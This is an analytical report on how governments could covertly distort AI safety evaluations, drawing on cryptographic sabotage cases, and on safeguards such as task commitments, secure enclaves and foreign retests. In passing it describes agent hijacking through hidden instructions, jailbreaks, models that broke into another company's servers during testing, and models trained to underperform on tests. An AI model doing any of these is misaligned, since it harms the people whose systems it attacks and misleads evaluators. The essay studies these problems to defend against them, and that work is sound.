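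An institute could also make a model look weaker by making little effort to get its best performance. For agent tests, the US centre limits how much text a model can read and write, and a tighter limit makes the model stop sooner. The centre says its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public software test, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and these limits. Since honest evaluators already differ in this way, a low score is weak evidence of interference.

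Testing a model with too little effort can also make it look safer than it is. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the centre tested *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in the emails or documents that an AI agent reads. None of the publicly available attacks worked. The centre then used software that searches for attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 resisted these better than other open-weight models but worse than the closed American ones. An institute that stopped after the public attacks could have truthfully reported that every attack it tried had failed.

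The developer is best placed to notice when evaluators put too little effort into a test, because it knows what its model can do. But a developer that wants to release a model has little reason to complain that a test underestimated the model's hacking ability. It would complain about an unfairly harsh result, though outsiders might dismiss the complaint as self-interested.

### Grading and publication

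A state that interfered with grading could change which answers count as successes. This is fairly easy to detect when a program checks whether software works, and harder when another model judges a written answer. The centre's biology test, for example, measured whether GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. If the centre had not disclosed this, readers could have assumed that detailed answers were correct.

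Anyone with the full transcripts can grade the answers again. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) describes how OpenAI invited two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate an incident in which its models broke into another company's servers during testing. They reconstructed the events from about 1,300 transcripts. If an institute keeps its transcripts secret, only its own staff and people it gives access to can do this kind of check.

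Selective publication can mislead readers without any false statement. For example, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack step by step. The centre published both results, but readers would have been misled if it had published only one.

A publisher can also exploit random variation between test runs. If an institute ran the 200-task hacking test five times and published only the lowest score, that score would on average be about 3 percentage points below the model's true rate. Readers would not know about the other four runs, although staff would.

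Readers can sometimes see that results are missing but not why. Since June the US centre has published assessments of Chinese models but apparently none devoted to an American one, although it gives American models' scores for comparison. The public instruction to evaluate Chinese models explains part of this imbalance, but a secret decision to protect an American company would produce the same pattern.

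### Shared software, staff and funding

Evaluation institutes share tools, so interference in one place could affect results in several countries. The US centre runs its agent tests with Inspect, the British institute's testing software. If someone altered how Inspect runs a test or records a success, both institutes could publish the same wrong score, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Such a general fault would be a poor way to help one company, because it would affect every model tested.

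Inspect is open source, so anyone can look for such a change, but a case from cryptography suggests that finding it might take a while. *Surreptitiously Weakening Cryptographic Systems* (Schneier, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015) describes how a maintainer of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, removed two lines of encryption code in 2006 because a debugging tool had flagged them. This left each affected system with one of only 32,767 possible keys. Nobody noticed for almost two years, although the code was public. It was apparently an honest mistake, but deliberate sabotage could have looked the same.

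A government can also weaken testing by cutting an institute's staff and budget. With fewer specialists, the institute will run fewer tests or borrow experts from an agency with its own interests, as NIST did with Dual EC. The budget and the departures may be public, but outsiders cannot trace their effect on a particular score.

Staff are the most likely to notice interference at almost every stage, but they may be afraid to report it. The two former officials who described the US centre's new reporting line to the Associated Press, in the article carried by ABC News, asked for anonymity to protect current employees from repercussions.

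### Comparing a cipher with an evaluation

Schneier and his co-authors proposed criteria for comparing ways of weakening a cryptographic system. The criteria cover how secret a weakness is, how useful it is to an attacker and how many people it affects. A high rating is good for the saboteur. The authors use "saboteur" for anyone who introduces a weakness, even by accident, so a high rating is not evidence of intent.

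The table applies most of the criteria to Dual EC and to a secret change in an evaluation's task mix. The ratings for Dual EC come from the paper, and those for the evaluation are inferences.

| Criterion | Dual EC, according to Schneier and colleagues | Secret change to a task mix |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to detect | Medium | High while the tasks are secret |
| Needs few people | Low | Medium: a few people choose the tasks, but colleagues may notice |
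| Deniable | Low | High: experts can defend many different mixes |
| Severe | Medium | High near a threshold, otherwise low |
| Hard to remove | Medium to high | Low: the next test can use a new mix |
| Affects many people | Low | Low, unless the model is widely used or others copy the test |
| Can single out a target | Low | High: it can be fitted to one model |
| Only the saboteur can exploit it | High | Low: anyone can misuse a dangerous model that passed |

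Deniability is the most important difference. The paper rates Dual EC low on deniability because nobody could give an innocent reason for knowing its secret number. That seems slightly too harsh, since no public evidence proves that the NSA kept the number, and a former NSA official has offered an innocent explanation for the generator. But the NSA had to explain where two particular points came from, while an evaluator accused of choosing a biased mix of tasks could say that experts disagree about which ones matter.

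The paper finds that weaknesses only the saboteur can exploit tend to require more people and be harder to deny. One example is the export version of Lotus Notes, a 1990s email program. It encrypted 24 bits of each 64-bit key so that the NSA could read them. The agency then had to search only 40 bits, while everyone else had to search all 64. The company described this in its documentation.

A false test result gives a state no such exclusive advantage. If officials clear a model by hiding how well it can hack, foreign spies and criminals may be able to use it too. A cautious agency therefore has less reason to pass a dangerous model than it had to promote Dual EC. The risk of misuse by outsiders is lower if the state can restrict who has access to the model.

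Schneier and colleagues do not count the shortened DES key as surreptitious, because everyone could see its length. Similarly, if an institute published a lenient threshold, readers could criticize it and compare it with the score themselves.

The paper also describes a subtler strategy of steering a standard towards a design so complicated that honest engineers make mistakes. Deniability is very high because people will blame the committee or the engineers. The equivalent in AI would be to keep a testing standard so vague that institutes could follow it and still reach almost any result. This equivalent is speculative, but such vagueness would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary compromises of committee work.

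### Where the comparison fails

A cipher does not change, so once its specification is public, anyone can examine it for as long as they like. Researchers found the weakness in GEA-1 more than 20 years after its design. An AI company may replace or withdraw a model within months, after which nobody can repeat the original test. Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can keep a copy. Anyone with a copy of GLM-5.2 can check the centre's results on the public tests, which makes its findings on Chinese models easier to verify than its findings on closed American ones.

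Secrecy is also easier to justify in AI testing than in cryptography. Cryptographers expect a good cipher to remain secure when everyone knows how it works, so a secret cipher should usually raise suspicion. Secrecy about AI test questions is not suspicious in itself, because the questions lose their value once developers can train on them. Car crash tests have less of this problem, because a carmaker that knows how the test works can strengthen the car, which usually protects real passengers as well.

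Evaluation results are also noisier. GLM-5.2's score on PortBench had a standard error of 4.5 points. With errors of that size, the scores of two equally capable models would differ by 10 points or more about one time in nine. Researchers studying GEA-1 could generate a million random designs and show that chance almost never produced one as weak. Nobody can yet test a suspicious AI score this way, because institutes have not published how much their untampered results vary.

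Even an honest evaluator may miss behaviour that a model does not show during testing, so if a model passes an evaluation and later causes harm, that does not prove that a state interfered.

### Why open pressure may be the larger risk

A government with power over AI companies may not need to rig a test. When the Commerce Department issued an export-control order against Anthropic in June, for example, it gave the company 90 minutes to comply, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, according to Protect Democracy. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted that the government did not publish the order.

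The government took two leading models off the market without publishing a test result. Anthropic said officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a possible *jailbreak*, a way to get past a model's safeguards (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Lawfare, the company also claimed that many openly available models had the same weakness. Both claims are Anthropic's, and the government may have had better evidence that it did not share.

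Open political pressure is quick and does not require technical staff to keep a secret. The known American cases, including the halt on publication and the removal of a director, all involve political control rather than falsified scores. On present evidence, open pressure is a larger risk in the United States than falsification.

A state still has two reasons to prefer covert rigging. First, open pressure provokes opposition, and the government lifted the export controls on both models after 18 days. A false score might never provoke opposition. Second, a foreign intelligence service cannot order an American or British institute to change a result. It would have to work covertly, for example through an employee or a change to shared software, much as an intruder altered Juniper's code.

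Open pressure can also make covert rigging easier, because a government that drives out experienced staff and stops publication loses some of the people most likely to catch a false score. Protect Democracy's lawsuit seeks only the unclassified rules of the American testing framework, not the benchmark or the threshold. Yet The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the group.

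## Which safeguards worked, and which carry over to AI

The safeguards that stopped a doubtful cipher all took effect before anyone adopted it. Leaks and records requests came later and mostly explained what had gone wrong. This timing is a problem for AI testing because a company may release a model within weeks of its evaluation, leaving little time to correct a false result.

### How long the warnings took

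The table counts years from the date in the first column.

| Case | Weakness | Who warned the public | Years to warning | Years to withdrawal | Safeguard that failed or worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES (standard, 1977) | 56-bit key | Diffie and Hellman | Before adoption | 28 | Public key length exposed the problem, but critics could not force a change |
| TEA1 (standard, 1995) | 80-bit key worth 32 bits | Midnight Blue | 28 | Still in the standard in 2025 | No published design |
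| GEA-1 (design, 1998) | 64-bit key worth 40 bits | Nohl and Melette | 13 | 15 | No published design |
| Dual EC (NIST approval, 2006) | Constants that could hide a secret number | Shumow and Ferguson | 1 | 8 | No verifiable constants and too little expertise at NIST; a leak forced withdrawal |
| Juniper's altered Q (2012) | Constant swapped by an intruder | Juniper | 3 | 3 | No outside check of the shipped code |
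| Simon and Speck (proposal, 2014) | None known, but little explanation | ISO's experts | Before the vote | Refused after 3.5 | Demands for design reasons, backed by national votes |
| SIKE (contest entry, 2017) | Accidental mathematical flaw | Castryck and Decru | 5 | Never adopted | Open contest |

Publishing a design made the biggest difference to how soon outsiders found a problem. Outsiders took at most a year for DES and Dual EC, but 13 and 28 years for the two secret ciphers. However, a warning rarely got a standard withdrawn, because companies had already built it into their products. NIST removed Dual EC almost seven years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk, according to Kostyuk and Landau's dates.

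Open contests have the best record. NIST's post-quantum contest eliminated SIKE and Rainbow before either became a standard. Their weaknesses were accidental, however, so nobody knows how well a contest would catch one that a skilled agency had hidden. The contest also took almost eight years to produce its first standards. An AI evaluator cannot take that long to judge one model, but it could hold a contest for testing methods, in which outside teams submit tasks and look for faults in each other's tasks.

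Experts at ISO demanded published design reasons for Simon and Speck, and this stopped the ciphers only because enough countries voted with the experts. The design reasons for DES were not published, so people distrusted its S-boxes for two decades even though they were sound. An AI institute could easily explain why it chose its tasks. The main objection is that a capable evaluator can give respectable reasons for many different choices.

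Foreign votes have a mixed record, since ISO also adopted Dual EC when few delegates knew who had designed it. Voting helps only when the voters know enough to object. It can protect international standards for AI testing, but not the result of a particular test, because countries do not vote on those results.

There appears to be no public case of in-house experts at NIST rejecting a weakened NSA design. The evidence for in-house expertise is the damage done without it, when four cryptographers left Dual EC largely to the NSA. Expertise carries over to AI better than most safeguards because somebody has to judge whether a test is sound even when its details are secret. It is also expensive. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts the US centre's budget at $15 million, more than the $10 million the Associated Press reported, and calls even that too small for systematic testing. A government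 can also remove the experts, as the centre's loss of two directors showed.

Records requests have only raised suspicion or explained failures. Bernstein's lawsuit revealed how many NSA employees worked with NIST's post-quantum team, but it did not change any standard. Keeping full records of AI tests would cost little and let a later investigator regrade the answers. But officials can withhold classified files and, in Britain, anything GCHQ supplied.

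A leak in 2013 turned NIST against Dual EC within days and forced its withdrawal. By contrast, a leaked diplomatic cable that described TETRA's encryption as under 40 bits had no visible effect on the standard. The Dual EC leak probably had more effect because cryptographers had already explained the flaw and the leak supplied the missing evidence of motive, whereas nobody outside had published an analysis of TETRA's TEA1 cipher. Leaks are also unpredictable and can expose legitimate secrets, so a testing system should not depend on them.

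### Constants that anyone can check

A *verifiable constant*, also called a "nothing up my sleeve" number, is a number in a standard whose origin anyone can check. For example, the hash function MD5 derives constants from the sines of the whole numbers 1 to 64. A designer who uses such numbers seems to have had no freedom to choose convenient ones.

Generating Q verifiably from a published phrase would probably have prevented the back door in Dual EC. Even if the NSA had tried a million phrases, it would not have known the secret number *d* for any of the resulting Qs.

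Verifiable constants give less protection against the danger Felten described in NIST's curves, that a designer who alone can recognise weak curves could keep generating curves until a weak one appears. Such a designer can vary the method for generating the curve instead of the seed. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2015), a satirical guide for saboteurs, works out how easy this would be.

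The team had no real weakness to hide, so it used a visible substitute, the string BADA55 in one of the numbers that define the curve. That number has 128 base-16 digits, so the string should appear in it by chance about once in 136,000 curves. The team then listed plausible ways to generate a curve from a natural constant, using 17 constants and their reciprocals, about two places to start reading the digits, an average of 1.5 ways to round them and ten hash functions. These choices alone give 34 × 2 × 1.5 × 10, or about 1,000 recipes.

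Further choices, such as the length of the starting value, brought the number of possible recipes into the millions. The team ran about a million (2²⁰) of them in a few hours on its computer cluster. About eight should have contained the string by chance, and the team picked one that started from cos(1). The BADA55 Research Team's website, *BADA55 Crypto*, presents the curve as "new and improved" and gives a reason for each step. A reader who saw only this recipe could not tell how many others the team had tried.

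Unexplained starting values, like the seeds behind NIST's curves, leave even more room for manipulation. Bernstein and colleagues needed seven hours on 41 graphics cards to find a seed whose curve had a property that occurs once in about four billion curves.

Bernstein and colleagues also found that people may not check a verifiable constant. Brainpool, a German consortium, published a procedure in 2005 for generating its curves from the digits of *e*. The procedure does not produce any of Brainpool's standard curves below 512 bits. A later Brainpool document contains a procedure that does, but the researchers found no mention of the mismatch in the consortium's documents. They do not accuse Brainpool of sabotage.

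One remedy is to give the designer fewer choices. SafeCurves, a website that assesses elliptic curves, gives its best rating for this to procedures that explain every choice, for instance by taking the smallest number that meets stated security criteria. Another remedy is to use random numbers that nobody controls. CryptoExperts' *Million Dollar Curve* proposed a curve based on draws from many national lotteries in February 2016. A reply on a cryptography mailing list, also titled *Million Dollar Curve*, objected that people have rigged lotteries before. An attacker who controlled the last few draws would have great freedom to choose the curve.

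AI evaluators have at least as much freedom as curve designers. An evaluator with four defensible options for each of ten decisions, such as the prompts, the time limits and the weight of each subject, can build 4¹⁰ different tests, which is also about a million. Running them all would be too expensive, but an evaluator who already has the model's answers can try thousands of scoring rules and weightings with little extra computation. Evaluators should therefore fix these choices before they run the model.

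### Fingerprints of secret tasks

A *commitment* lets outsiders check that an evaluator has not changed its tasks, without seeing them. The evaluator adds a random value to each task, runs the result through a hash function and publishes the output, a short fingerprint. The random value stops outsiders from guessing a task and testing their guess against the fingerprint. If the evaluator later changes even one character of the task, the fingerprint no longer matches.

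Suppose an institute commits to 200 tasks and then secretly alters 20 of them. An auditor who wants to keep most of the tasks secret opens 20 at random. The chance that all 20 are unaltered is:

(180/200) × (179/199) × … × (161/181) ≈ 0.11

The auditor has about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one altered task. Opening 40 tasks raises this to about 99 per cent. If the institute altered only two tasks, an auditor who opened 20 would have a 19 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, but altering two tasks can move the score by at most one percentage point.

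These checks cannot detect bias in the original choice of tasks. If officials chose the harder mix of hacking tasks before committing, each fingerprint would match and the model would still score 38 per cent instead of 50. The institute could reduce this risk by committing to a pool of 1,000 tasks, half of them web tasks, and letting a public lottery select 200. The lottery would have a less than 1 per cent chance of drawing so few web tasks that the model's expected score fell below the 45 per cent threshold. But somebody would still have to choose the pool, and that choice could also be biased.

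Commitments take almost no computation. The main expense is an auditor with the right clearance, and each task the auditor opens is one more that could leak. Institutes should also commit to the prompts, scoring rule and threshold, since changing any of these can reverse a result.

### Tests inside secure hardware

A commitment does not show that the evaluator ran the test as promised or that the developer supplied the right model. A *secure enclave*, a sealed-off part of a computer chip, can help with both. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software running inside the enclave with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.

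In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) used an enclave to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model without Google seeing the questions or the evaluators seeing the model. Each side checked the signed fingerprint, approved the other's code and sent its files encrypted. The enclave ran the test and released only the agreed results. One set of questions, never before given to any model, came from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute supplied another set, on harmful content in a local context.

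The paper puts the computing overhead below 5 per cent, citing tests by the chip's maker, NVIDIA. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. Google also kept a lot of control in the pilot. It owned the model and the cloud service, and its services signed and verified the report on what was running in the enclave. Some of the software that ran the model was proprietary, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it.

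An enclave is secure only if the chip maker and the cloud company do not work together against the user. That is a reasonable assumption about two businesses, but less so when the suspected saboteur is a government that could put legal pressure on both. A foreign institute that tested an American model in an enclave would still rely on American hardware.

In March 2026, the US centre, CAISI, agreed to work on privacy-preserving methods for AI evaluations with OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software ran the pilot (Collins, 2026, *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*).

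*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier design that also addresses the risk that a developer has one model tested and sells another. The enclave publishes a signed record that links the score to the fingerprints of the model, test code and questions. Customers who later use the model in an enclave can check that it is the one in the record.

The prototype was expensive because it used ordinary processors. Producing 100,000 *tokens* (words or parts of words) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure graphics chips to cut the overhead to about five times the normal cost. They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed version scored 51.4 per cent on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9 per cent for the full version on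 a graphics chip.

Running the test on enclaves from several manufacturers would reduce the need to trust any one manufacturer. But it would also create more ways for secrets to leak, because a single broken enclave could expose the model and the questions.

### Mathematical proofs of a score

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust a chip maker. In a *zero-knowledge proof*, one party convinces another that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. For a language model, those numbers are the weights, the billions of values the developer set during training.

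*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this to evaluations. The auditor first fixes the measure, such as how well the model predicts a text. The auditor chooses the test texts only after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. The developer then runs the model and sends the score with a proof that the committed weights produced it.

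Checking the proof takes less than half a second, but producing it is slow. The table compares published figures for several methods. *DiFR* (2025) and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) both report times for zkLLM, an existing system.

| Method | Parameters in the model | Time to produce the proof | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose proof, in *DiFR* | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds | One token |
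| zkLLM, in *DiFR* | 13 billion | 803 seconds, plus 986 for the commitment | One pass through the model |
| zkLLM, in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | 7 billion | 388 seconds | One pass through the model |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 131 seconds | The main operations, for 512 tokens |
| Sampling proof, in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | 7 billion | A few milliseconds | A sample of the calculation |

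A model writes its answer one token at a time, so the time needed adds up quickly. At zkLLM's speed on the larger model, *DiFR* estimates that a 2,000-token answer would need about 23 days for the commitments and 18 for the proofs. An agent that works on a hacking task for hours produces far more text than that. The leading models are also much larger, and Trask and colleagues describe them as growing beyond trillions of parameters.

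zkLLMPoT avoids some of this cost by scoring how well a model predicts a given text, instead of having it write an answer. That makes the method less useful for measuring what an agent can do. It has another drawback for secret tests, because the developer sees the texts in order to run the model on them. The evaluator can use each text only once before it has to assume that developers could train on it.

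The sampling method is fast enough for everyday use, but it checks only part of the calculation. For now, secure hardware is more practical for large models, and proofs suit small models or occasional spot checks. Neither can show that the evaluator chose fair tasks.

### Public rules and a separate assessor

A government could publish its methods and thresholds and keep only the tasks secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests publishing a list of the abilities that trigger a review, as an AI equivalent of key length. It points out that export controls on computer hardware already use public measures such as processor speed. Publishing a threshold has almost no downside and prevents officials from moving it unnoticed after seeing a score.

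The objection to a public threshold is that developers could aim just below it. The rule would still have worked if they did this by making their models less dangerous. But a public threshold would also help developers cheat by training their models to do badly on the test, so the tasks and some of the test formats need to stay secret.

Publishing the rules would leave open who applies them. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps both to set the rules and to apply them. In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed that federally funded research centres do the testing. These are nonprofit or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the companies they assessed.

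The full plan appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The agencies would still write the classified benchmark. A developer would give a research centre access to its model, and the centre would test the model on an isolated network and keep complete logs. For each standard, the centre would report whether the model exceeded the threshold, did not exceed it or could not be classified. The NSA's director would then make the final decision.

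The federation estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. With 15 to 30 evaluations a year, each would cost $1 million to $5 million at first. The first-year total is at least twice the US centre's budget, but small compared with the damage a dangerous model could do.

The main objection is that these assessors would not be very independent of the NSA. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors all four proposed centres, and the NSA sponsors one of them, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. The plan would still help, because the director would have to overrule a written report to clear a dangerous model. The plan would work best if Congress also received the report.

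A civilian assessor would be further from the codebreakers. The Federation of American Scientists says the US centre has too little money and staff to test models within 30 days, and that the order keeps authority with national-security agencies. The federation's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* describes another option, a federally funded AI laboratory under the Commerce Department. The laboratory would have more technical capacity than the centre, but the same minister could pressure both.

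### A clearinghouse for auditors

Private auditors could also test models, but a developer that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies. Developers would pay for the system through an opt-in fee.

Neutral assignment would make covert influence harder, because a state could not know in advance which firm to approach. It would work better if the clearinghouse drew the names at random in public. The clearinghouse itself is the weak point, because it could remove an auditor's accreditation after an unwelcome result. The proposal acknowledges that recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence of federal agencies, and it calls on Congress to ensure that those agencies can still oversee private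 auditors. A developer that dislikes the system can also stay out of it, because the fee is opt-in.

### A second test in another country

A government that controls its own agencies and auditors would find it harder to control a foreign institute. If institutes in two countries tested the same model separately and committed to their results before comparing them, a large distortion should show up. With 200 tasks each and scores near 50 per cent, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so a 12-point distortion would usually stand out but a 4-point one would not. Each institute would need about 1,250 tasks for a 4-point gap to reach two standard errors.

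This calculation assumes that the institutes use comparable methods. The international network's joint tests have not established how much results differ between honest institutes, so publishing that figure for a few open-weight models would be a useful first step.

A second test roughly doubles the cost, but access is the bigger obstacle. In September the White House reportedly asked companies to withhold models from Britain, which shows how easily a government can block a foreign test. Britain is also not ideal for checking the United States, because GCHQ and the NSA work closely together and may want to keep the same flaw secret. Singapore or Japan might be better. Secure hardware could make developers more willing to take part, since the foreign institute would never hold a copy of the model.

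### Later disclosure and protected staff

Some details must stay secret during a test but can be released later. IBM's designer explained the DES S-boxes in 1994, and outsiders could then check his account against the published tables. Executive Order 13526 of 2009, which set the rules for classifying US government information, let sensitive material stay classified for up to 25 years, with a default of ten years when officials could not set an earlier date. Even ten years is too long for AI, where a company may retire a model within months.

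A better rule would require the government to release scores and methods after a year or two, and the tasks once the evaluator stops using them. If the government published cryptographic hashes of the classified files at the time of the test, outsiders could later confirm that nobody had changed them. The main burden would be the time officials spend reviewing each file. Agencies would object that old tasks reveal which attacks they can detect, and officials could keep a task in use to avoid releasing it. A delayed release also comes too late for people who have already relied on a false result, although officials may be more careful if they expect the files to be released.

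Staff can raise the alarm much sooner if the law protects them. The US Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal employees, including those at NIST, but not NSA employees. They have separate protection when they report wrongdoing through approved channels, such as an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but not when they give classified information to the press. Britain's main whistleblowing protections similarly exclude GCHQ staff.

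Protection should extend beyond government employees. In the Dual EC case, the NSA told Don Johnson, who worked for a private company, to keep quiet about a safer Q. Contractors, auditors and developers' staff would need the same right to report interference in an AI test, and someone with technical knowledge to report it to. Johnson told Kelsey about the NSA's objection, but Kelsey missed its significance.

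A reporting channel costs little to run, but a person who loses an honest dispute about methods can mistake it for sabotage, and an inspector general may have no staff who can tell the difference. A committed test plan would help, because an employee could point to a specific change made after the commitment.

### A rule for flaws found during testing

An agency that wants to exploit a flaw can withhold it from a report without changing a test's score. The United States has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose such flaws, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under the charter the White House published in November 2017, agencies submit newly discovered software flaws to a board drawn from about ten departments and agencies. The board weighs the flaws' value for intelligence and law enforcement against the risk to users. Under the charter, disclosure is the right choice in most cases.

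Its record is hard to judge. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 per cent of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure does not show how serious the undisclosed flaws were, or how long the agency had used the others before disclosing them. The first official public count covered the 2023 fiscal year. It listed 39 disclosed flaws, including ten that the government had kept secret after an earlier review, but did not give the number still secret.

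The best-known failure involved a flaw in Microsoft Windows that the NSA had reportedly used for about five years. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's attack tool, and in May the WannaCry worm used it to disrupt British hospitals and many other organisations. The NSA had kept the flaw secret on something like the "nobody but us" assumption, and lost exclusive use of it when the tool was stolen.

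A similar rule for AI evaluations would cover flaws that a model finds in other people's software and ways around the model's own safeguards. Testers would tell the affected company first, then publish after a fixed period, such as 90 days, unless a board granted an extension. The board would report each year how many flaws it was withholding and for how long. Hickok notes that Executive Order 14409 already creates a clearinghouse for sharing information about vulnerabilities, which could handle the notices.

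The rule would require a small staff and a way to handle the volume of flaws, since a capable model can find them faster than companies can repair them. Intelligence agencies would object that they would lose useful tools. They would, but keeping such flaws to themselves is less useful now that several companies' models can find them.

Two features of the existing process should not carry over. The NSA, which has an interest in secrecy, provides the secretariat. The charter also allows agreements with private and foreign partners to restrict disclosure. An AI rule with the same exception could miss many of the flaws it was meant to cover, because testers usually examine unreleased models under confidentiality agreements.
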